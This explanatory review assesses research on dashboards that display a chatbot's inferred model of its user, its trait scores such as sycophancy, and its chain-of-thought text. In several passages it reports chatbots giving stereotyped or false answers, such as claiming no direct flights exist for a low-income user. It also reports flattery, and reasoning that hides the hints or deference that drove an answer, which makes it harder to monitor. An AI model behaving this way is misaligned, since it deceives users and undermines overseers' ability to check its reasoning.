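They also needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They found no suitable real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900, instructing the models, for example, to make the user male and ensure that the conversation reflected this. As a check, they had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the text. Its guesses matched the assigned labels for 88% of the conversations about age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not judge education reliably. The researchers dropped a non-binary category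 because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and records the activations at its last token. At each layer of this model, they are a list of 5,120 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

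p = σ(x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x₅₁₂₀θ₅₁₂₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x stands for the activations and θ for the weights. As an illustration, suppose there were only three activations, with values 1, −0.5 and 2, and that a probe for "male" gave them weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The total would be

0.8 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.8

and σ(1.8) is 0.86, or 86%. Training adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Each category has its own probe, which separates it from the other categories of the same attribute, so the readings for "child", "adolescent", "adult" and "older adult" need not add up to 100%.

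The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. At the best layer, accuracy was 98% for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

Asking the chatbot would have been simpler, but when the researchers asked it for the user's gender, it refused to guess in 88% of the conversations. In one example, the model's middle layers pointed to the right gender, but the last two layers replaced it with the start of a refusal. A refusal to guess is therefore poor evidence that the model has inferred nothing.

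### How the controls change the answers

A probe can detect something in the activations that the model never uses. To find out whether the user model affects the answers, Chen and colleagues changed it and watched what happened. They added a vector v to the activations x, multiplied by a strength N:

x′ = x + N × v

For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as what to wear on a first date. The model answered each question twice, once with a push towards one group, such as men, and once with a push towards a contrasting group, such as women. The researchers then had GPT-4 match the two answers to the groups, which it would get right half the time by guessing.

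The vectors came from the probes' weights. The probes that were best at reading an attribute were not the best at changing it, so the researchers trained a second set, called control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's own message.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading probes** | | | | |
| Accuracy of reading | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
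| Success in steering | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| **Control probes** | | | | |
| Accuracy of reading | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Success in steering | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

TalkTuner uses the reading probes for its gauges and the control probes for its buttons. The directions that steered the chatbot best therefore differ from the ones the gauges show, although steering with the reading probes' directions also changed most of the answers.

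In one of the questions, a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed the user model towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot replied that there were no direct flights. A traveller's income doesn't affect which flights exist, though it might be helpful to suggest cheaper ones to a poorer traveller. Someone who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on the chatbot's model of them.

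These tests show that the chatbot can respond to a change in its model of the user, but not how much that model affects ordinary replies. The researchers chose questions likely to show a difference and applied a strong push at ten layers. A push can also move the activations outside their normal range, which the researchers suspect happened with the reading probes.

### Nineteen people and three interfaces

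In the user study, 19 people tried three versions of the interface: an ordinary chat window, one with the dashboard beside it, and one with the dashboard and its controls. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan, one for each version. Every gauge began at "unknown" and later showed the most likely category with a percentage. In the third version, participants could pin a category at 100% or 0% and get a new answer.

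The researchers compared the readings with the age, gender and education that participants reported. They had not asked about socioeconomic status. After six turns of conversation, the readings were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

The 78% is less impressive given that gauges that always showed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right for 82% to 86% of the whole group's attributes. All 19 participants had a degree, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women. The comparison is rough because not everyone chatted for six turns, and only six of the women chatted for more than four.

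The gauge showed the wrong gender for three of those six. One had asked for camping ideas, another had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and the third had written, "I don't own any dresses." Chen and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to establish a difference between men and women.

Eight participants were surprised that the user model existed or that it was so accurate, and seven felt that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. Five said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven were concerned about privacy. Still, participants rated their wish to see the user model in future at 6.1 out of 7, and they were more willing to use the full dashboard again than the plain chat window. The paper reports randomising the tasks but not the order of the interfaces, so novelty or practice may explain some of the preference for the dashboard.

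Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its user model was. One trusted it more when the readings were correct because it then seemed to have the right idea of who they were and what to look for. The researchers describe this as users calibrating their trust, but nobody scored the chatbot's advice, and a chatbot that is right about a user's age can still give that user a bad exercise plan.

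The controls lowered some people's trust because they exposed stereotyped answers. Nearly half of the participants found biased behaviour. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he moved his socioeconomic status setting towards low. Three received more detailed answers when they set gender to male. A woman who got better answers with that setting said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her own profile.

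These discoveries were about the chatbot's answers, so they gave people a better reason to change their trust in it than a correct guess about their age did. But chatbots often vary their replies to the same question, so a user who changes a setting once and gets a shorter answer can't be sure the setting caused it. The user may be convinced by a pattern that isn't there, as users of the E-meter were when its needle moved at random.

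### Wrong about the user but faithful to the model

The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man in the study, although he had not stated his gender. The gauge showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. The reading was wrong, but it matched the chatbot's answers and explained the suggestions. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of match several times but did not count how often.

A reading of the user model can thus be right or wrong in two ways. It is accurate about the user if it matches the person, and faithful to the model if it matches what drives the answers. For a male user, there are four possibilities:

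| Gauge | Chatbot answers as if to a woman | Chatbot answers as if to a man |
|---|---|---|
| Female | Inaccurate but faithful: he can see why he is offered dresses, and correct it | Inaccurate and unfaithful: he may try to correct something that has no effect |
| Male | Accurate but unfaithful: the gauge hides the reason for the dresses | Accurate and faithful |

Users can easily check whether a gauge describes them accurately, but they can check whether it faithfully shows the chatbot's model of them only indirectly, by comparing it with the chatbot's answers. They are therefore likely to trust a gauge that gets them right and dismiss one that gets them wrong. This is a mistake for a man to whom the chatbot is offering dresses, because a gauge that showed "male" would look reliable but wouldn't help him find the problem.

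TalkTuner's probes were also trained to identify the user accurately. Each conversation was labelled with the attribute the role-played user was meant to have, which may differ from the one the chatbot based its replies on. The two will usually agree when a conversation is full of obvious clues. But when the model misjudges someone, a probe that is better at identifying the person is less likely to show the model's mistake.

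The gauge's mistake about the woman who owned no dresses shows why this matters. If LLaMa2Chat had started to answer her as a man, the gauge showed a stereotype in the chatbot. If only the probe had learned the stereotype, from conversations written by another language model, the gauge indicated an error that the chatbot had not made. The researchers don't report whether her outfit suggestions changed, so either is possible. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, describes a workshop at Harvard where participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight.

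### What the percentage measures

If the gauge shows "Male 86%", a user might read the number as the chance that they are male, the chatbot's confidence that they are, or how much their gender is affecting the answers. TalkTuner presents it as the chatbot's confidence, but it is the output of the probe, which reflects how closely the current activations resemble those from role-played conversations with male users.

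A probe's accuracy doesn't determine what percentage it should show. If the three weights in the earlier example were twice as large, the total would be 3.6 instead of 1.8, and the same activations would give a reading of 97% instead of 86%. Both probes would put the user in the same category, so they would be equally accurate. The size of the weights depends partly on a training setting the researchers choose. Chen and colleagues report how often the top category was right, but not whether readings of 86% were right 86% of the time.

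Even a probe that is well calibrated on its training conversations can be badly calibrated for its users. In the training data for education, one user in three had been to college, so a reading of 50% for "college" from a well-calibrated probe means that the clues in the conversation have doubled the odds from 1:2 to 1:1. If 90% of the chatbot's users have been to college, the odds start at 9:1 and the same clues raise them to 18:1, a chance of about 95%, but the gauge would still show 50%.

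The percentage also doesn't show how much the chatbot's answers depend on the category. A strong reading for gender may change advice about clothes but not the answer to a sum. Once the user pins a category, the bar shows 100% because the user set it there, so the same bar is sometimes a measurement and sometimes a control.

### How much of the reading comes from the words alone

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether TalkTuner's probes needed the language model. He trained a classifier on the same released conversations, using only counts of words and short letter sequences.

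| Accuracy | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| TalkTuner's reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

All four differences are within the margin of error. The probes' high accuracy is therefore no evidence either way about whether the model had worked out anything about the user beyond what was plain from the wording. The conversations were supposed to reveal the attribute, so almost any method would have done well on them.

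When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. This suggests that the classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a man or a teenager. A probe trained on the same data could have learned this too.

Chen and colleagues report better evidence for TalkTuner. Without further training, its gender probe correctly classified 85% of Reddit users from five of their comments, averaging the rates for men and women. The comments were real, though they too may have contained obvious clues to gender. The steering tests, which Garg's analysis does not cover, are stronger evidence, because a word count can't change a chatbot's answers.

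### User models in newer systems

Later studies suggest that a user model is easy to read when users describe themselves and much harder in ordinary conversation. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reused TalkTuner's unfinished sentence with several later models, and its probes reached 100% accuracy on messages in which users introduced themselves. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested probes on real people's conversations with Gemma and Llama models, and the probes identified users' demographic groups better than simple guessing in only some of the later layers.

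Part of the difficulty is that these probes are meant to detect facts about the user, which the model may not have picked up. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, instead tried to recover what the model's answers assume about the user, which they call its revealed belief. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its answer assumes that the user lives in Japan. They trained a second language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the user from the activations of Llama-3.1.

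On real conversations, the decoder's answers about gender matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the right gender 56% of the time. A dashboard based on this decoder would often look wrong to users, in some cases because it correctly showed the model's mistaken belief about them.

However, the beliefs a model reveals about a user depend on what it is asked to write. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. Only two requests, for a Wikipedia-style summary and for an obituary, were not heavily biased, and these worked only for gender and only in the smaller of the two models they tested. If a model portrays the same user as a woman in a story and a man in an obituary, a single gender gauge can't accurately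 show both.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, also aim to measure the model's beliefs about the user. They had three newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer multiple-choice questions about the user after each of about 58,000 texts. Roughly half were real conversations, and the rest were prompts designed to get around safety rules. The researchers then trained probes to predict the models' answers from their activations.

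They also trained probes on requests that began with an explicit statement or a stereotyped hint about the user. On similar requests, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the first collection, they scored about 0.4, while probes trained on that collection scored about 0.7. TalkTuner's role-played conversations were less artificial than one-line hints, but the result suggests that gauges tested only on text written for the purpose may be less accurate on other text.

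The same study suggests that "unknown" may be the wrong label for the start of a conversation. In all three language models, the average user model was a middle-income European man, though the probes were not very confident about these attributes, and the average partly reflects the texts the researchers used. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, note that a model may assume users live in the United States when it has no information about them. A user who sees "unknown" might conclude that the chatbot is making no assumptions, when it may be answering for a default person.

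Changing one attribute may also change others. In Llama-3.1-8B, Holmov and colleagues changed the model's answer about a chosen attribute 78% of the time, but its answers about the other attributes also changed 37% of the time. TalkTuner treats its four attributes as independent. If its controls have similar side effects, a user who sets income to "low" could get a simpler answer because education changed too.

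Another approach is to trace an inference about the user through the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) did this with prompts in which users shared a fact about themselves, such as lifting weights at the gym, and then asked for a biographical summary box. The dataset was deliberately artificial because, for the method to work, the inference must appear explicitly in the model's output.

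All of these studies needed access to activations, which the companies behind the main commercial chatbots do not give to outsiders, so only those companies could add a dashboard to them. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that leading models change their behaviour according to who the user seems to be but rarely mention it. Users of those models therefore can't expect to learn about such inferences from the replies.

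### Testing whether the dashboard improves predictions

Participants in the TalkTuner study learned that a chatbot can have a model of its user, which some of them had never imagined. The study doesn't show that they could then predict the chatbot's answers better. The closest questionnaire item was about whether the replies had changed as expected after participants used the controls, and people can easily believe they expected a change once they have seen it. The participants were also mostly students and researchers with science or technology backgrounds, and the language model dates from 2023.

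A fair test of whether the dashboard helps people predict the chatbot's replies would have to include conversations in which the chatbot is wrong about the user. When it is right, people could predict a tailored reply from what they know about themselves, without looking at the dashboard. Participants could read two possible replies and choose the one they expect from the chatbot, with half of them seeing readings from a stranger's conversation instead of their own. If both groups did equally well, they would have learned from the dashboard that chatbots stereotype people, but not how this one was treating them.

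## A display of the chatbot's own traits during the conversation

TalkTuner showed people what a chatbot had inferred about them. Viégas and Wattenberg had also wanted to show the system model, the chatbot's representation of itself. Three researchers at the MIT Media Lab have since built a display of chatbot traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Users can easily tell whether a display has their age right, but there is no agreed way to measure how sycophantic a chatbot is. To test whether their display improved people's judgements of these traits, the MIT researchers compared those judgements with the display's own readings.

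### From contrasting prompts to a trait score

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) adapts a technique called persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the technique needs only a plain-language description of a trait, and developers can use the resulting vector to monitor a model's character or change it without retraining.

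To build a trait vector for empathy, the researchers had Claude write five pairs of opposing system prompts. One prompt in a pair might ask for compassion and care, and the other for detachment. Claude also wrote 40 questions about situations such as a close friend losing a job. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, answered every question under every prompt, which produced 5 × 2 × 40 = 400 replies. GPT-4.1-mini rated the empathy in each reply from 0 to 100, and the researchers dropped replies that didn't match their prompt. The trait vector v is the average of Llama's activations over the remaining empathetic replies minus the average over the remaining unempathetic ones.

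A trait score measures how far the model's activations lie along that vector. The software takes the activations a at the last token before the reply and calculates

s = a · v / ‖v‖²

Here a · v means multiplying each number in a by the matching number in v and adding the results, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. For example, with only two activations, suppose the average is (4, 2) for empathetic replies and (1, −2) for unempathetic ones. Then v is (3, 4), and ‖v‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. A chatbot with activations of (2, 1) scores

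(2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 25 = 0.4

With this formula, the two averages are always exactly 1 apart, but zero isn't necessarily halfway between them. In the example, they score 0.8 and −0.2, so a chatbot exactly between empathetic and unempathetic would score 0.3. With other numbers, its score could be negative. The display nevertheless treats zero as the boundary between a trait and its opposite.

### The sunburst chart

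The raw scores for different traits have different ranges, so the researchers rescaled them. They had Claude write system prompts that expressed each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible, and used the resulting scores as the ends of the scale. They then split each scale into two labels, so a score of −0.3 for empathy appears as 0.3 for "unempathetic" and 0 for "empathetic".

Users see these values on a circular "sunburst" chart. The inner ring has a green section for desirable traits, a red one for potentially harmful traits and a grey one for neutral traits. Each trait has a wedge that extends outwards from the ring, with longer wedges for higher scores. Hovering over a wedge shows a short definition and a percentage. The researchers preferred a circle to a list because it puts no trait first and its outline gives an immediate impression of the whole personality.

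Some of the trait names could mislead users. In the second study, "honest" is the opposite of "sycophantic", so a long green "honest" wedge indicates a lack of flattery rather than factual accuracy.

### The first study: designing a supportive chatbot

In the first study, 80 Americans each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would offer emotional support in difficult times. They predicted how strongly it would show each of eight traits, including empathy, humour and sycophancy. Then 42 saw the chart for their prompt, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could revise the prompt.

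The researchers compared the predictions with the trait scores. They counted the two ends of each scale separately and left out "toxic", because no prompt produced a positive score for it. Participants misjudged 11 of the remaining 15 traits. They expected more empathy, encouragement, honesty and humour, and less sycophancy and seriousness, than the scores showed.

People's predictions were still related to the scores. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so people who expected a more empathetic chatbot had generally written prompts with higher empathy scores. Karny and colleagues note that the rating scale may have made the predictions look too extreme, because participants rated each pair of opposite traits on a single scale from 0 to 10, which left only five steps in each direction. The scores were also unreliable for some traits. People seemed to overestimate how truthful their chatbots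 would be, but the truthfulness score did worst in the researchers' validation.

| Average | With chart | Without chart | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot after chatting (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the character they had designed (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | No |
| Versions of the system prompt | 1.64 | 1.58 | No |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 | No |

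Final trust differed by 0.46 standard deviations between the groups, but the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly. The group that saw the chart had reported slightly, though not significantly, more trust before the chat, which may explain part of the final difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that showing a chatbot's traits makes people trust it more.

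The chart also had no clear effect on the traits of the final chatbots or on people's confidence that they could predict unintended behaviour. Participants did not predict the traits again after seeing the chart, so the study can't show whether it corrected their expectations. They still rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05.

The chart may have given one participant a useful warning. They said they had asked for truth and honesty, the chart indicated that the chatbot did not prioritise these, and the chatbot then gave them false information. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for the chart to help most people, since almost any sensible prompt produces an acceptable supportive chatbot.

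### The second study: judging a chatbot before and after a conversation

For the second study, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (*Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, 2026) wrote two system prompts themselves and had 246 people judge the resulting chatbots. One prompt described a formal, obedient assistant, and the other described a bold, independent character willing to play any role. Both chatbots ran on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. The six traits were empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

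Each participant took part in two sessions, one with each chatbot. In each session, they read the chatbot's system prompt, rated the six traits from −10 to +10, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. In the second, 81 people again saw only definitions, 85 saw a static chart based on the system prompt, and 80 saw a live chart that changed after every turn.

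The live version also had a panel that plotted one trait over the conversation. Clicking on an earlier turn showed the chart for that turn and scrolled to the message. After each turn, the interface highlighted the trait that had changed most.

To calculate a person's error, the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to +1 and compared them with the trait scores:

error = √(sum of the six squared differences / 6)

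Suppose someone gives a chatbot the highest rating for empathy, +1.0, while its score is −0.38, and their other five ratings match the scores exactly. The one difference is 1.38, so the error is

√(1.38² / 6) = 0.56

Because squaring gives large differences extra weight, a single strong disagreement can produce an error close to the first-session average of about 0.6 to 0.7.

| Average error in the first session, without a chart | Assistant | Role-play character |
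|---|---|---|
| Before chatting, compared with the opening score | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| After chatting, compared with the opening score | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| After chatting, compared with the average score over the conversation | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After chatting, compared with the final score | 0.70 | 0.73 |

People's ratings were further from the scores after they talked to the chatbot. Karny and colleagues conclude that conversation does not help users form an accurate picture of the chatbot's behaviour. But the result would also make sense if the scores were wrong, because people who had seen how the chatbot behaved would then have had good reason to disagree with them.

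In the second session, people who saw either chart had smaller errors than those who saw none. The difference was 0.49 standard deviations before the chat and 0.36 after it, when the researchers measured error against the average score over the conversation. Against that average, the live chart reduced error more than the static one (d = −0.32). The benefit was concentrated in the role-play sessions, where scores varied more from message to message. The live chart had no clear advantage when the researchers used the opening or final scores instead.

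People who saw no chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.27 points. People who saw a chart showed no significant increase in either, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the charts prevented overconfidence. They may be right, but a significant rise in one group and not in the other does not prove that the groups differed. The rise in confidence was also only just significant (p = .046). The result for trust differs from that of the first study, where the people who saw the chart ended up with more trust.

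### A display that supplies its own standard

The researchers measured accuracy against the same scores that the charts displayed. Before the chat, people could see the chart next to the rating form. After the chat, the form appeared in the chat area, probably with the chart still beside it. People with a chart could therefore look up numbers that the others had to guess.

A smaller error in the second study shows that people's ratings moved towards the scores. It shows that they understood the chatbot better only if the scores were accurate. Similarly, if people guess the weight of a suitcase, those who can see a scale that reads 5 kg too low will guess closer to its reading, but further from the true weight, than those who can't.

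Karny and colleagues reply that people could not just copy the answer after the chat, because they had to integrate what they saw across the whole conversation. This is partly convincing for the live chart, which showed a new reading after every turn but never the average. The reply doesn't cover the ratings before the chat, when the effect was largest and people could see the chart for the opening score. Integrating the readings also doesn't make them accurate. If every reading is 0.3 too low, a user who averages them perfectly will also be 0.3 too low.

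Another result suggests that most people did not just copy the chart. The researchers also checked whether people rated each trait on the correct side of zero, for example by rating a chatbot as empathetic when its empathy score was positive. In the first session, people were right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and the charts in the second session made no significant difference. Someone who copied the live chart would have been right nearly every time.

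The charts may instead have led people to give less extreme ratings. If a trait's score is +0.2, changing a rating from −0.9 to −0.5 reduces the difference from 1.1 to 0.7, although the rating is still on the wrong side of zero. Short wedges on the chart could lead people to moderate their ratings without teaching them which traits the chatbot had. A chart from another chatbot might then reduce the difference almost as much, so a test of the charts needs a placebo version, as a test of the E-meter did.

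### Kind replies and a negative empathy score

One participant, P224, read kind replies from the chatbot while its displayed empathy score stayed negative. The researchers' formula would count a rating of this chatbot as empathetic as an error by the user, but either the user or the display could have been wrong.

Users may mistake a chatbot's politeness for empathy. A chatbot can thank someone warmly for sharing a problem and then ignore how they feel. A chart that showed the difference would be useful, especially to someone who relied on the chatbot for emotional support.

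GPT-4.1-mini sorted the replies used to build the vector by how empathetic they sounded, so the vector represents a difference between two kinds of text and does not separately measure sincerity. This makes it harder to argue that P224's replies were empathetic in their wording while the chatbot was "really" cold inside. If P224's replies were as empathetic as those in the positive group, a negative score was a measurement error.

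The formula can produce such errors because zero need not be halfway between the two kinds of reply. The timing of the reading could also cause them. The researchers built the vector from activations during replies, but the score uses the activations just before a reply begins, so it may partly reflect how emotional the user's message is. In that case, a friendly chat about holiday plans could get a low score just because nothing in it called for empathy.

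Before the study, the researchers simulated conversations to see how much single messages changed the scores. Claude wrote messages meant to draw out each trait or its opposite. The results for the assistant were:

| Trait and its opposite | Change after a message meant to draw out the trait | Change after a message meant to draw out the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic / unempathetic | +0.66 | −0.12 |
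| Sophisticated / simplistic | +0.39 | −0.22 |
| Robotic / human-like | +0.46 | −0.45 |
| Romantic / platonic | +0.37 | −0.01 |
| Sycophantic / honest | +0.06 | −0.23 |
| Toxic / respectful | +0.24 | −0.28 |

Messages meant to draw out empathy raised the score a lot, while those meant to draw out the opposite barely lowered it. The score may already have been near the bottom of its range in ordinary conversation. Or the chatbot may have stayed kind when Claude tried to make it cold, in which case the small change was correct.

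The sycophancy score is similarly ambiguous. Messages meant to draw out flattery changed it by only 0.06, either because the chatbot resisted them or because the score missed the flattery. A user watching the chart for flattery would need to know which. Several people who had not seen the scores could settle P224's case by reading the conversation and rating the chatbot's empathy.

### What the validation tested

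Karny and colleagues recognise that wrong readings would mislead people, and they tested their vectors before the second study. For each trait, Claude wrote 100 system prompts, ten at each of ten levels of intensity. The researchers combined each prompt with 20 questions and checked whether the trait scores rose with the intended level. For every trait, a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores (R² of at least 0.90). In the first study, R² had ranged from 0.34 for hallucination, the scale that included truthfulness, to 0.90.

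The scores therefore change with how strongly a prompt was written to express a trait. But a high R² does not show that zero is in the right place. Suppose prompts at five rising levels of empathy score −0.9, −0.7, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1. They lie on a straight line, so R² is 1, yet the chart would label even the most empathetic prompt "unempathetic". People did little better than chance when tested on which side of zero a trait fell, and that test depends on zero being in the right place.

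The test material was also similar to the material used to build the vectors. Claude wrote the system prompts for both, and half of the 20 test questions came from the set used to build the vectors. The researchers took their readings from the layer of the model with the best average result on this test, which makes the reported figures slightly optimistic. Real users write less predictable messages, and their conversations run for many turns.

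The researchers compared human labels for 60 prompts with the levels they had asked Claude for, to check whether Claude had written prompts of the intended strength. The comparison makes the intended levels more credible, but it doesn't test whether the scores match the replies people received.

Researchers could test the scores independently by asking people who had not seen the charts to read samples of the chatbot's replies from the participants' conversations and rate the six traits. If the scores matched these ratings more closely than the participants' unaided judgements did, users could learn from the display. If not, the smaller errors in the second study could mean that participants had replaced their own judgements with less accurate ones.

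When they validated the vector, the researchers also didn't test whether it affects the replies, although they describe it as causally responsible for the trait. Checking this would require a steering test like the TalkTuner team's.

### Who controls the readings

A chatbot provider could measure a trait accurately and still display it dishonestly. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could show less sycophancy than it measured to make its product look safer, and that this could affect how much users believe the chatbot's factual claims. Users couldn't easily notice, because they can't see the activations and may find flattering replies objective.

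A provider could get a similar result without reporting a false measurement, because it also chooses the scale. If a chatbot's raw score is 0.2 and the scale's maximum is 0.4, the chart shows 50%. If the provider sets the maximum at 0.8, the chart shows 25% for the same score. Neither percentage means much unless users know how the provider chose the maximum.

In their first paper, Karny and colleagues propose a standard trait label that chatbot platforms could adopt, like the nutrition label on food. A common scale would make selective scaling harder, but outside testers would still need access to the model to detect false readings. They can recalculate the scores for an open model such as Llama if they know which version, system prompt and vectors the company uses, but they would need the company's cooperation to check a closed commercial model.

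### Another internal reading tested on non-experts

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of reading of a model's internals on people without a background in AI. A language model processes text through a series of layers and normally turns only the last layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, so users can read a word for each layer. These words are approximations, and later layers may lead to a different prediction.

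PatchLens also lets users test whether the activation behind a reading affects the model's answer. In one example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user drags an activation from a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower into this one, and the answer changes to "Paris". This technique, called activation patching, shows that the activation can change the answer in this pair of sentences, but it doesn't show that the model always stores the information there.

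In the experiment, 32 people used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a small language model works. Both groups then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about language models. The PatchLens group got 7.44 right on average, compared with 8.66 for the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect of using PatchLens instead of Transformer Explainer could plausibly range from 2.8 fewer correct answers to 0.3 more.

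The PatchLens group nevertheless rated their own understanding slightly higher. When the researchers converted these ratings to the same scale as the test results, the PatchLens group's ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one topic for the other group. This fits the concern that readable internals can make people feel they understand a model without knowing much about it, but the evidence is weak because most topics had a single question and a middle rating on a five-point scale doesn't really mean that someone expects to be right half the time.

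In an earlier workshop, thirteen philosophy students used the logit lens in a programming notebook. Afterwards, some felt more able to explain how language models produce text, but others, by contrast, felt less able. Those whose confidence fell had been the most confident beforehand. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a correction, because these students were making competent observations, but they did not test the students' knowledge.

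The PatchLens users were also more willing to experiment. Twenty-one of the 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 who used the diagram. PatchLens required a prompt and the diagram did not, which explains some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that people without technical training will experiment if the interface lets them.

The MIT team's chart shows readings but doesn't let users change them. Karny and colleagues suggest adding controls that adjust a trait directly, though they note that strong adjustments can make a model less capable. Such controls could also help users check the chart. A user could ask the same question several times at the original sycophancy setting and several times at a lower one. If the replies were just as flattering at the lower setting, the user would have a reason to doubt that the vector behind the sycophancy wedge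 causes the flattery.

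## Showing users the chatbot's written reasoning and search steps

Gauges of the user model and charts of trait scores need access to a model's activations, which few products offer. Many products show text while a chatbot prepares its reply, such as "Let me check the dates first" or a list of web searches. Anyone can read this text, and it looks like a direct view of how the chatbot reached its answer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether the text helps people judge answers and whether people understand it correctly.

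### What the screen shows while a chatbot "thinks"

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The working helps because every token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. It then only has to add two numbers already in its context to get 408.

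Companies differ in how much of their chatbots' reasoning they show. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, published in May 2026, DeepSeek's R1 model shows the full chain of thought, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which anyone can download, write a commentary for the user that differs from their reasoning.

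Other displays list actions and sources, such as Claude's search steps and ChatGPT's "Sources" panel.

A summary can mislead users because it leaves out part of the chain of thought, or because the chain of thought itself leaves out something that affected the answer.

### Whether the text reports what drove the answer

A chain of thought can be unfaithful to what drives the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested for this by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured option B. If a model chose B with the hint and another option without it, the hint had presumably changed the answer. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Often it did not, so a reader would have seen an argument for B and no sign of the remark that led to it.

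In everyday use, the hint is often the user's own opinion. Someone who tells a chatbot that they suspect a faulty thermostat may get a chain of thought that blames the thermostat after several sensible steps. If the user's suspicion determined the answer, the displayed reasoning makes deference to the user look like an independent diagnosis.

Even when a model leaves a hint out of its written reasoning, the rest of the text may still affect its answer. In a long multiplication, the intermediate results probably determine the final one, whereas a model can pick an option in a quiz without writing anything first. The chain of thought may therefore be a better guide to how the model reached its answer on problems that it can't solve without writing out steps. But even useful steps may not make sense to a reader. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites experiments in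 which models reached correct answers through steps that had no clear meaning. The problem also doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning harder to check for signs of unwanted behaviour.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced later ones. Their 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, read reasoning by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on simple school maths problems. In each of 50 questions, the researchers marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Participants had to choose the earlier sentence whose removal would change the target, and saw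 how the changed target would begin.

The researchers had found the correct answers by experiment. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always picked the most likely token, to remove randomness. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or lower meant the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and 8 or higher meant it had not.

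Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Neither a background in science or technology nor spending longer on a question made a clear difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but this shared choice was right only about 40% of the time.

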